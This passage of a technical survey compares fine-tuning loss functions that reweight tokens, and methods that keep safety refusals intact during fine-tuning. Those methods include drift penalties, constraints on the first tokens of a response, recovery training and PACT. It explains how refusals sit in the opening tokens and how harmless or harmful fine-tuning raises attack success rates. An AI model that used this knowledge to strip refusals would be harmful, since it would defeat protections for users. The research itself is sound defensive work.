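| α | Push at p = 0.01 | Push at p = 0.5 | Push at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (cross-entropy) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.35 | 0.095 |
| 1 (DFT) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 0.0005 | 0.035 |

DFT's gradient is about a tenth smaller than cross-entropy's on a token with a probability of 0.9, but 100 times smaller on one with a probability of 0.01. Weighting cross-entropy's gradient by p^α, where p is the token's probability, makes the gradient on the token's logit largest at p = α/(1 + α), so raising α moves the emphasis towards tokens that already have a high probability. Focal loss, an older method from computer vision, moves the emphasis towards low-probability tokens by multiplying cross-entropy by a power of 1 − p.

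### The capability continuum

Whether unlikely tokens should be imitated less strongly depends on why the model finds them unlikely. Li, Qiu and colleagues compared the losses in domains that their base models knew well, partly or hardly at all. Their rough measure of prior knowledge was the average probability that a base model gave the demonstrated tokens before fine-tuning. It was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, about 0.5 on medical reasoning, and about 0.01 on puzzles about words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters.

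The table gives average accuracy for mathematics and medicine, and exact matches for the puzzles, in per cent.

| Domain and model | Before training | Cross-entropy | −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |
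| Puzzles, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

In medicine, no loss was clearly better on average, but results varied widely between tests. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, −p scored 13 points higher on GPQA questions and 10 points lower on another set. On the puzzles, training with −p made Qwen2.5-7B's answers less similar to the correct ones than they had been before training, lowering the similarity score from 45 to 10.

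Li, Qiu and colleagues attribute the puzzle result to −p reinforcing unreliable tokens to which the model gives high probability. But the loss raises the probability of only the demonstrated tokens, and the puzzle demonstrations were correct. A simpler explanation for the failure to learn is that −p has little effect on demonstrated tokens to which the model gives low probability, though this does not explain why the answers got worse.

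In mathematics, ignoring unlikely tokens matters more than cancelling the 1/p weight exactly. Cross-entropy restricted to tokens with a probability of at least 0.2 scored 38.2 per cent on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slightly more than the −p loss. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on only the most probable tenth of tokens beat standard SFT whichever loss was used, and most of the damage from standard SFT came from the least probable tenth. These results also suggest that the models learned little new mathematics. A model can learn little from tokens it already predicts almost perfectly, so training probably helped it to use what it knew and to present its solutions properly.

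When the researchers varied α, mathematics accuracy rose until α reached about 1 and then stayed level up to 10. The puzzle results were best at 0.1, the lowest value they tried. In general instruction tuning, the better loss also depended on model size. Cross-entropy did better for the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tried, with 3 billion parameters, while −p did better at 14 billion. −p also did better on code, but cross-entropy did better on instructions in low-resource languages.

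They also prove that −p reduces error faster than cross-entropy when the model is strong, and more slowly when it is weak. The theorem covers only the first instant of training in a simplified setting where the weak model gives every token the same probability. Their practical advice is to measure the base model's probabilities on the new data before choosing a loss, and the experiments support this better than the theorem does. They note that this measure can mislead when a model is confidently wrong.

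### Tokens the model has yet to learn

*Navigating the Pareto Frontier of Alignment* argues that DFT severely hinders the learning of new concepts because its gradients vanish on unlikely tokens. In a toy calculation with a vocabulary of two tokens and logits trained directly with a step size of 0.1, raising a demonstrated token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 28 steps with cross-entropy and about 540 with DFT.

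The paper's own method, spectrum-adaptive fine-tuning (SAFT), interpolates between cross-entropy and probability weighting and adjusts the balance during training. For example, an α of 0.5 pushes a token with probability 0.01 ten times as strongly as DFT does and a tenth as strongly as cross-entropy does. SAFT improved results on mathematical benchmarks and also worked on general conversation.

TALR, from *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), takes the simpler approach of setting a minimum weight, so no token drops out altogether. Lin, Wang and colleagues also found that simply using a smaller learning rate prevented much of the damage that SFT does to general abilities, while performance on the new task remained comparable. A comparison at a single high learning rate can therefore exaggerate the benefit of changing the token weights.

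Entropy is another way to distinguish useful surprises from harmful ones. It measures how widely the model spreads its probability across possible next tokens, regardless of which token the demonstration contains. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting mainly to "confident conflicts", where the model gives the demonstrated token a low probability and is confident in a different one. The method weights each demonstrated token by the entropy over the model's most probable tokens, divided by its maximum possible value.

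In the three-token example this weight is 0.82, so C keeps most of the gradient it would get under cross-entropy. If the model's probabilities were 0.89, 0.01 and 0.1, C would still have a probability of 0.1, but the weight would fall to 0.35. DFT gives C a weight of 0.1 in both cases. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) also uses entropy, in a loss that resembles cross-entropy when the model is uncertain and DFT when it is confident.

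Entropy is a good guide if the model's confidence is justified. If the model is confidently wrong, the demonstrated token that would correct it is also a confident conflict, so the loss weakens the correction.

### Weights that reinforce themselves

DFT recomputes its weights from the model as it trains, so a token that gains probability also gains weight. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) observed the effect of this when they trained LLaMA-2-7B with DFT on 10,000 medical exam questions. They sorted the tokens of held-out answers into five groups by their probability before training. The probabilities of tokens in the highest groups soon approached 1, while those in the lowest group fell towards 0.

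PriFT takes its weights from a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning. The table compares weights from the two sources by average accuracy on three medical tests. The model scored 31.4% before training and 33.4% after plain SFT.

| Tokens used for training | Current model chooses | Frozen model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable half | 27.3 | 30.6 |
| Least probable half | 33.8 | 35.7 |
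| Highest-entropy half | 31.0 | 33.9 |
| Lowest-entropy half | 24.3 | 27.4 |

The frozen model was the better source of token probabilities in every comparison. Accuracy reached 35.8 when its probabilities were used as DFT-style weights instead of to select half the tokens. Training on the least probable half worked better than training on the most probable half, the opposite of the result in mathematics. In medicine, much of what the model had to learn was apparently in the unlikely tokens.

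The frozen copy must be made before fine-tuning starts, because token weights from a copy already trained on 2,000 examples worked much less well. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with token weights from the frozen copy instead of the current model, the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by 14.8 percentage points. This suggests that DFT had narrowed the range of solutions the model would try.

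However, frozen weights do not help the model learn new knowledge. In the two-token calculation, fixing the weight at 0.01 increases the number of steps from 540 to about 2,800, because the weight no longer grows as the token becomes more likely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their probability weights can suppress important tokens in specialised domains. They offer a second version, PriFT-mass, which selects tokens by cumulative probability under the frozen model and depends less on a token's absolute probability.

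### Anchoring the model

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that DFT moves a model far from its starting point in medical training. They add a KL penalty towards the base model:

L_ASFT = L_DFT + λ · KL(base, current)

The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with a λ of 0.05 for anchored SFT. The medical results are for LLaMA-2-7B and the mathematics results for Qwen2.5-7B.

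| Training | Medicine, 10,000 examples | Medicine, 100,000 | Mathematics, 10,000 | Mathematics, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| Anchored SFT | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

With 10,000 medical examples, DFT alone left the model worse than before training, but adding the anchor produced the largest gain in the column. With 100,000 examples, DFT outperformed SFT even without an anchor. The same kind of penalty did not help plain SFT, so the benefit depends on combining it with DFT. Zhu, Su and colleagues also prove that DFT optimises a tighter lower bound than SFT on a reinforcement learning objective. That objective again rewards exact copies of the demonstrations, so the proof has the same limits as the original derivation.

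*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using anchored SFT on a model with 744 billion parameters, with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. This version computes the penalty only on the demonstrated tokens, as r − 1 − log r, where r is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current model.

That shortcut can keep unlikely tokens from becoming much more likely. DFT raises a token's log-probability with strength p, and the penalty lowers it with strength 0.1(1 − r). For a token that starts at a probability of 0.01, the two cancel at about 0.011, so training on its own examples barely changes it. The same happens to any token that starts below 0.025, unless updates from other examples raise its probability past the range where the penalty is stronger. The original penalty, which covers the whole vocabulary, doesn't cause this problem. Under that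 penalty, with a λ of 0.05, the token that starts at 0.01 could rise to about 0.95.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) limits how fast a token's probability can rise. Its loss uses the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under a recently saved copy of the model. An unlikely token starts with the full cross-entropy gradient, but once its ratio passes 1.28, it gets no more gradient until the saved copy updates. If the probability rises by a factor of 1.28 between updates, moving from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 16 updates.

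When LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on long mathematical solutions, it scored 35.9 per cent on mathematics with proximal SFT and 36.8 with SFT. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, SFT reduced the score from 78.1 to 33.5 per cent, while proximal SFT reduced it only to 69.8. For anyone adapting a finished assistant, keeping most of its ability to follow instructions is worth the slightly lower mathematics score.

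### Weighting and rewriting whole examples

An entire demonstration can suit a model badly, even if each token has a sensible weight. *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each example's DFT loss by a second weight, exp(−β · max(0, c)), where c is the example's average cross-entropy per token, measured in standard deviations above the batch average. With the paper's β of 1, this weight is 1 for an average example, 0.37 for an example one standard deviation harder, and 0.14 at two standard deviations.

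The method can also rewrite examples that stay difficult. After 3,000 training steps, and every 1,000 steps after that, it selects the hardest 0.5 per cent of the dataset and gives each selected response a 50 per cent chance of being replaced by one the model generates. The method beat both SFT and DFT on mathematics, code and problems with images. The published algorithm doesn't check whether the new response is correct, so rewriting can replace a difficult but valuable example with the mistake that example was meant to correct.

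### Where the remaining probability goes

When DFT gives a token a weight of 0.1, the other 0.9 of the target is the model's current distribution, which contributes no gradient. The loss reduces its trust in the demonstration and puts nothing in its place. Xie and colleagues fill this gap in Target-SFT with help from a teacher, a second model. They keep DFT's weight on the demonstrated token and fill the rest with a blend:

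blend(k) ∝ p(k)^(1−η) · teacher(k)^η

The constant η sets the teacher's influence. If η is 0.5 and the teacher assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the target becomes (0.31, 0.22, 0.46). C's value is then much higher than the 0.19 it has under DFT. If the teacher's probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.85 and 0.05, the target is (0.27, 0.55, 0.18). The teacher's probabilities can therefore be used to distinguish a correct answer that is unfamiliar to the model from a careless example, which is not possible using the model's own probability.

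Target-SFT outperformed the alternatives in all ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset that Xie and colleagues tested. It also used knowledge from another model, so the form of the target may not explain all of the improvement.

Label smoothing softens the target without a teacher by spreading a fixed share of the probability evenly over the vocabulary. With a share of 10 per cent, the upward push on the logit of a demonstrated token with a probability of 0.01 falls only from 0.99 to 0.89, so the model still imitates an odd or mistaken token at almost full strength. The main effect is to limit overconfidence, because the loss pushes a demonstrated token's probability back down once it passes about 0.9. But nearly all of a large vocabulary is nonsense at any given position, and a model that matched the target exactly would choose a token at random about one time in ten.

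*LP-SFT* (2026) raises the demonstrated token's probability as ordinary cross-entropy training does, but preserves the base model's relative preferences among the leading alternatives. In the three-token example, it would keep A twice as likely as B while C's probability rises, whereas cross-entropy lowers A's logit twice as fast as B's.

GEM, from *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), changes the point at which training stops. Its gradient uses a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, so in the three-token example it pushes A down four times as hard as B. GEM therefore takes probability mainly from the most likely alternative to the demonstrated token and takes little from the less likely ones.

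The sharpened copy's probability for the demonstrated token also approaches 1 sooner than the model's, so GEM's push on that token fades earlier than cross-entropy's. In a two-token vocabulary, when the model gives the token a probability of 0.9, GEM's push is only 0.012, compared with 0.1 for cross-entropy. At 0.01, both push at almost full strength. Li, Qiu and colleagues group GEM with losses that lean on the model's prior, but they classify losses by where the gradient is largest, and by that criterion GEM belongs with cross-entropy.

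On LLaMA-3.1-8B, GEM beat cross-entropy by 5 points in chat and 8 in code generation when the model could make several attempts. It often matched cross-entropy with half as many attempts, and it reduced forgetting of earlier abilities by 83 per cent.

### Refusals and harmful answers

The main experiments on DFT, the capability continuum, PriFT, anchored SFT and compatibility-aware DFT do not measure refusals or compliance with harmful requests. Zhu, Xie and colleagues ran experiments on "human alignment", but these concern chat quality and general ability. On AlpacaEval 2, a Qwen3-4B model had a length-controlled win rate of 23.3 per cent after proximal SFT followed by DPO, compared with 17.0 per cent after SFT followed by DPO.

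The effect on safety therefore has to be inferred. Weights that shrink with the model's probability should slow the learning of any response the model finds unlikely, whether good or bad. If a model readily helps with harmful requests, the first word of a refusal might have a probability of 0.01. In the two-token calculation, DFT needs about 19 times as many steps as cross-entropy to raise that probability to 0.5. If a model reliably refuses, the first word of a harmful answer is unlikely, so DFT should also slow the damage from harmful examples.

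That protection would probably be weak. Once the example has supplied a compliant opening, the model may assign high probability to the rest of the harmful answer, and DFT would then down-weight it much less. Entropy weights could make refusals even harder to teach, because a refusal is a confident conflict for a model that strongly predicts compliance. Compatibility-aware rewriting might even replace the refusal with the model's own harmful reply.

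To make fine-tuning safer, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, train one model on harmful answers and another on useful ones. They then rank tokens by how much better the harmful model predicts them than the useful one does, and drop the top 10 per cent from the loss. Their training data mixed 90,000 ordinary examples with 22,000 harmful ones.

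GPT-4o preferred the resulting LLaMA-3-8B model to one trained on everything for 87.5 per cent of the harmful requests in HEx-PHI. Dropping random tokens gave a win rate of 65.0 per cent against the same baseline, and SEAL, which removes whole examples, gave 68.8 per cent. The baseline was easy to beat because it had learned from all 22,000 harmful answers, and a win rate does not show how often the better model still complied with harmful requests. Ignoring the first five tokens of every response also improved safety, but it made the model less useful.

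*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) constrains the tokens on which an aligned model and its base version differ most. It reports attack success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, of between 13.5 and 29.5 per cent after fine-tuning.

Token selection can also reduce emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated areas. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) scored each token by how much training on bad medical advice had raised its probability. The top 5 per cent of tokens accounted for 32 per cent of the total score. In the Llama model, these tokens tended to express unwarranted certainty and were seldom medical terms, even after adjusting for how rare each token was. Leaving high-scoring tokens out of a fresh training run reduced misalignment by a factor of 23 in Llama and 36 in Qwen, while leaving out the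 same number of random tokens had no effect.

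## Penalising drift from an aligned model

A drift penalty limits how far a model's next-token probabilities move from those of an aligned reference model, whereas reweighting or dropping tokens limits what the model learns from its new examples. The developer doesn't have to list the behaviours worth keeping, because the reference model gives a probability for every possible next token in any text. But the penalty discourages the changes the developer wants as well as harmful ones.

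### The uniform KL penalty

The simplest version adds the same penalty at every position in the response. Let r be the reference model's next-token distribution and p the trained model's. The loss is then one of

L = L_SFT + λ · KL(r, p)

L = L_SFT + λ · KL(p, r)

The first order is easier to analyse. KL(r, p) equals Σ r(k) log r(k) − Σ r(k) log p(k). The first sum does not depend on the trained model, and the second, with its minus sign, is cross-entropy with the reference distribution as its target. Its logit gradient is therefore p − r, and the gradient of the whole loss is

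g = (p − one-hot target) + λ(p − r)

This is zero when

p = (one-hot target + λr) / (1 + λ)

which is also the implied target after dividing out the total weight of 1 + λ. In the three-token example, the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the example response contains C. With a coefficient of 1, the target is (0.3, 0.15, 0.55). With a coefficient of 0.1, it is (0.05, 0.03, 0.92). A stays twice as likely as B in both. The penalty works like label smoothing, except that the spare probability goes to continuations the reference model considers plausible.

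KL(p, r) has no fixed target of this kind, but one can solve for the point where its gradient balances that of cross-entropy. The table shows the probability C would reach if the model trained on this one position until its probabilities stopped changing.

| Reference probability of C | Coefficient | With KL(r, p) | With KL(p, r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 | Above 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
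| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

KL(r, p) grows without limit as the model's probability for a token that is likely under the reference approaches zero, so some probability always stays on the alternatives to C. This holds almost regardless of how likely C is under the reference. KL(p, r) has a ceiling, which is 2.30 when the reference gives C a probability of 0.1 and 6.91 when it gives C 0.001. With a small coefficient, this penalty barely restrains the model in either case, while a large coefficient strongly discourages the model from moving probability to a token that is very unlikely under the reference.

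KL(p, r) penalises a loss of refusals more heavily than KL(r, p) does, where p is the fine-tuned model and r is the reference model. Suppose the reference model opens its reply to a harmful request with "I" (for "I cannot") 99.9 per cent of the time and with "Sure" otherwise, and fine-tuning makes the two equally likely. KL(r, p) is then 0.69 and KL(p, r) is 2.76.

Both penalties have zero gradient at the start of training, because the two models are identical then. The first update is therefore the same as in plain SFT, and the penalties affect only later updates.

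### Reference probabilities and prompts

A drift penalty needs the reference model's probabilities on every batch. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that switching the adapter off restores the reference model. With LoRA, the penalty therefore adds one forward pass per batch and uses very little extra memory.

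When all the weights are trained, the penalty requires a second copy of the model. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained this way using KL(p, r), computed over the whole vocabulary at each position, and had to cut the number of examples each GPU processed at once from four to one. Computing the penalty on the demonstrated tokens alone, as in the Palmyra version of anchored SFT, saves memory but can stop the model from learning unlikely tokens.

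The choice of prompts matters as much as the order of the divergence. Both groups computed the penalty on the training data. If those data are mathematics problems, the penalty measures drift on mathematics, and it helps preserve refusals only because limiting drift there tends to limit it on other prompts. Protecting refusals directly requires comparing the two models on harmful prompts as well.

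A simpler approximation is to sample the reference model's answers to some extra prompts and add them to the training set. The average cross-entropy on text sampled from the reference equals KL(r, p) plus a constant, so ordinary SFT on these answers penalises drift on the prompts the developer picked.

Elcock and colleagues fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics and code, then compared 112 alignment scores with those of the original models. Scores rose or fell by an average of 4.68 percentage points without a penalty and 2.29 points with a penalty coefficient of 0.5. But plain SFT improved alignment scores about as often as it worsened them, and the penalty reduced the improvements too.

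Kaczér and colleagues show that the penalty can hinder learning when a task contradicts the reference model. They wrote algebra exercises in which the symbols for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing swap meanings. After plain SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 30 to 38 per cent of them. With a KL penalty whose coefficient was 0.1, it solved no more than 1 per cent. The same penalty did no harm on reading questions in Faroese, perhaps because the answers come from a passage in the prompt.

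The failure on algebra is larger than expected from the coefficient. With KL(r, p) and a coefficient of 0.1, the target probability of each demonstrated token is still at least 0.91, which should make exact answers rarer but not eliminate them. The penalty may have been stronger in practice, for instance if the code summed it over the tokens of a response while averaging cross-entropy. A coefficient is hard to interpret unless the paper also states how it scales the two terms.

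### Safety in the first few tokens

A uniform penalty weights every token of a response equally. Qi, Panda and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens. They compared aligned and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on harmful answers to 330 requests, measuring the KL divergence between their predictions at each position. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned models continued it much as the base models would.

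The opening words of a response also strongly affect whether it is harmful, even in base models with no safety training. Base Llama-2 gave harmful responses to 68.6 per cent of the requests, but to only 2.1 per cent when Qi and colleagues forced its responses to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For base Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its measured effect by changing only how a response begins.

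Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace this concentration to the gradient. A base model can already continue a refusal that has begun, so it gives the later tokens of a demonstrated refusal fairly high probability before any safety training. The cross-entropy gradient scales with 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct token, so it is small for these later tokens. They prove that the gradient at late positions becomes very small if the base model gives each later token a probability close to 1.

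Real models are less certain. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama models and found that the probability of each next token rose sharply after the opening but settled at roughly 0.5, where the cross-entropy gradient is still at half its full strength. The tendency described by the theorem is real, but it probably does not account for the whole effect.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also changes the first tokens of a response most. An aligned model assigns high probability to openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the responses in many task datasets go straight to the answer, so the first tokens get the largest gradients. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Samsum, a set of dialogue summaries, the attack success rate rose from 1.5 to 22.1 per cent within ten updates, then reached only 25.5 per cent after more than 600. They hypothesise that the large early updates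 to ordinary openings also disrupt the openings of refusals.

### Limiting how far each token can move

Qi and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a loss whose strength can vary by position. For the demonstrated token y at position t, let

Δ = log r(y) − log p(y)

This is zero at the start of training and becomes negative as the model learns the token. The softplus function, S(z) = log(1 + exp(z)), is a smooth version of max(0, z). The constrained loss at position t is

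L(t) = (2/β) · S(βΔ)

where β can differ from one position to the next. Its two limits explain what β does. When β is small, S(βΔ) is approximately log 2 + βΔ/2. Multiplying by 2/β gives a constant plus Δ, and Δ is itself −log p(y) plus a constant, so the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. When β is large, the loss approaches 2 · max(0, Δ), which is zero whenever the token is at least as probable as under the reference model.

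Between these limits, the gradient shows how the constraint takes hold. The slope of the softplus is the sigmoid, so

∇L(t) = −w ∇log p(y), where w = 2σ(βΔ) = 2 / (1 + (p(y)/r(y))^β)

The weight w is 1 at the start, as in plain SFT, and shrinks as the token becomes more probable than under the reference. The table gives w for three values of β. The last column repeats the earlier two-token calculation, in which plain cross-entropy took about 28 steps.

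| β | w when the log-probability has risen by 1 | w when the probability has risen tenfold | Steps from 0.01 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 66 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 7,700 |

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.1 for the rest. This makes it almost impossible to learn an opening that the aligned model was unlikely to produce, even from examples that contain it, while the rest of the response trains nearly as usual.

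They also derive the loss from a reinforcement learning objective with a separate KL coefficient at each position. In effect, though, the loss weights tokens rather than penalising KL divergence. Because the weight w is always positive, it slows the rise in a token's probability but never reverses it, and it places no direct limit on how the other tokens share the remaining probability. The loss resembles proximal SFT, except that the reference copy stays fixed.

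### Results and the effect of warm-up

The experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The table shows results for Llama-2 after fine-tuning on harmless data from Samsum, database queries (SQL) and GSM8K. ASR is the attack success rate, and the task score measures word overlap for Samsum and SQL and accuracy for GSM8K. All figures are percentages. Warm-up means the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten updates.

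| Training | Samsum: ASR | Samsum: task | SQL: ASR | SQL: task | GSM8K: ASR | GSM8K: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 25.5 | 1.5 | 14.9 | 1.5 | 25.5 |
| SFT | 23.4 | 51.7 | 15.4 | 99.1 | 3.3 | 41.7 |
| SFT with warm-up | 3.8 | 51.9 | 3.3 | 99.1 | 2.9 | 41.6 |
| Constrained SFT without warm-up | 23.1 | 50.2 | 2.0 | 98.6 | 3.1 | 37.2 |
| Constrained SFT with warm-up | 3.2 | 50.1 | 3.2 | 98.5 | 2.0 | 37.4 |
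| β of 2 at every token | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.6 | 92.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The paper's main comparison is between SFT with both the constraint and warm-up and SFT with neither. On Samsum, using both reduced the attack success rate from 23.4 to 3.2 per cent and lowered the task score by 1.6 points. But warm-up alone reduced the rate to 3.8 per cent without lowering the task score, while the constraint alone left it at 23.1. On SQL, either warm-up or the constraint was enough on its own. On GSM8K, plain SFT did little damage, and the constraint lowered accuracy from 41.7 to 37.4 per cent. Gemma's refusals also survived plain SFT on all three datasets, so the constraint had almost nothing to prevent.

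Warm-up matters so much because w is 1 when training begins, so the constrained loss makes the same first update as plain SFT. A few large updates can break the refusals before the constraint takes hold, and gradual warm-up keeps those updates small. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that the loss of safety in harmless fine-tuning is often caused by poor optimisation choices rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

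Other methods make the constraint itself stronger at the start of training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) does this with a penalty on internal activations, because the activation pattern linked to refusal drifts fastest early on. To stop a model from picking up unwanted traits from seemingly unrelated data, *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a KL penalty that decays over training.

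The constraint has a clearer benefit when the training data are deliberately harmful. In those tests, warm-up alone usually left most of the damage in place, but adding the constraint kept Llama-2's attack success rate below 11 per cent. The position of the constraint also mattered. A β of 0.1 at every token gave little protection in the hardest of these tests. A β of 2 at every token protected refusals better than the mixed setting, but it reduced GSM8K accuracy from 25.5 per cent before training to 2.1 per cent.

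### Training recovery from a bad opening

A developer can also make refusals depend less on the first tokens, instead of guarding those tokens. Ordinary alignment data do little to help, because people seldom write examples that start to answer a harmful request and then refuse. A model that always opens with a refusal also seldom produces such examples during reinforcement learning.

Qi and colleagues built such examples from 256 harmful prompts, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a loss with two parts:

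L = α · [−log p(refusal | harmful prompt, first k tokens of the harmful answer)] + (1 − α) · [−log p(original model's answer | ordinary prompt)]

In half the cases k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The loss covers only the refusal, with the harmful tokens before it serving as context, so the model learns to stop and refuse but not to write the harmful opening. The weight α was 0.2.

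The second part of the loss keeps the model useful on ordinary prompts. Since the original model wrote the answers, this part approximates the KL(r, p) penalty on those prompts without running the reference model during training.

After this training, the KL divergence from the base model on harmful answers was much higher at later positions. When made to continue from the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model gave a harmful continuation in 4.5 per cent of cases, compared with 57.0 per cent before. Its win rate on AlpacaEval fell only from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

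The model also retained its refusals better during later fine-tuning. After plain SFT on Samsum, without warm-up or a constraint, its attack success rate was 2.1 per cent, compared with 23.4 per cent for the original model. It reached 42.0 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, avoiding the drop caused by the constrained loss. Recovery training is therefore more attractive than the constrained loss for harmless fine-tuning, provided the developer can alter the model before anyone adapts it. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data could still undo its effect. Adding the constraint helped in those cases, though Qi and colleagues found no consistent benefit overall from combining the two methods.

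Newer training methods can spread safety further through a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much alignment lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe response. Its method increased the average reduction between the 20th and 100th tokens from 3.3 to 9.0. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before answering it. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions extends through the assessment, peaks around the token that states the decision, and then fades. A strong constraint on the first five tokens would miss much of the divergence. Developers should therefore measure where an aligned model differs from its base version before deciding which positions to protect.

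### Constraining selected safety tokens

PACT, the method in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, selects tokens by their identity instead of their position. An aligned model first writes responses to harmful requests. At each position in these responses, PACT takes the probability that the aligned model gives each token in the vocabulary and subtracts the probability that its base version gives the same token. It averages these differences over all positions and requests, and the 50 tokens with the highest averages become the safety tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and "assistant", but also a comma and "or".

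To test whether these safety tokens matter, the researchers added 5 to the tokens' logits at every step while base Qwen2.5-7B answered harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 33.5 to 0.5 per cent, while the same change to random tokens had almost no effect. But adding 5 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by about 148, which may leave the model unable to write much besides refusals. Banning the safety tokens better tests how far refusals depend on them, and this raised the attack success rate only from 33.5 to 41.5 per cent.

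The full loss is cross-entropy plus a KL penalty over the safety tokens, with a coefficient of 3. Tokens whose probabilities alignment raised more get larger weights. PACT multiplies the reference model's probabilities by these weights and rescales them to sum to one, but does not apply the weights to the trained model. Suppose A and B are the only safety tokens, with weights of 0.1 and 0.3. Their reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 become 0.06 and 0.09, or 0.4 and 0.6 after rescaling. If PACT also rescales the trained model's probabilities for the two tokens to sum to one, they start at 0.67 and 0.33.

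This penalty therefore acts from the first update, unlike an ordinary KL penalty, and it raises B relative to A. PACT strengthens some refusal words as well as preserving them, which may be why some models became safer than they were before fine-tuning. However, if the rescaling works as in this example, the penalty pushes the logits of A and B equally in opposite directions, so it does little to stop both tokens from losing probability to C.

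PACT also corrects a weakness in the reference model. When a training example is harmful, the reference predicts each token from the harmful text before it. Qi and colleagues found that an aligned model in that position behaves much like a base model, so a penalty for departing from it can preserve compliance. PACT mixes in the logits that the reference produces from the response alone, without the prompt. Their share depends on how widely each model spreads its probability over the safety tokens. The formula keeps this share between 27 and 73 per cent at early positions and reduces it later in the response.

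The baselines were plain SFT, Qi and colleagues' constrained SFT, and two methods that act on the model's weights. Safe LoRA projects weight changes onto directions derived from the difference between an aligned and an unaligned model, and AsFT adds a penalty based on a similar difference. The table gives results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K and on AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic. A minority of the training examples were harmful. StrongREJECT, like HarmBench, is a set of harmful requests, and the figures for both are attack success rates.

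| Training | GSM8K accuracy | StrongREJECT | HarmBench | AG News accuracy | StrongREJECT | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 1.6 | 7.0 | 83.2 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| SFT | 81.7 | 71.3 | 94.5 | 89.9 | 83.7 | 95.0 |
| Constrained SFT | 56.0 | 10.9 | 80.0 | 89.3 | 16.9 | 45.5 |
| Safe LoRA | 73.7 | 15.7 | 44.5 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 95.0 |
| AsFT | 80.5 | 9.3 | 48.0 | 89.1 | 30.7 | 70.5 |
| PACT | 80.9 | 9.3 | 29.5 | 89.1 | 5.8 | 13.5 |

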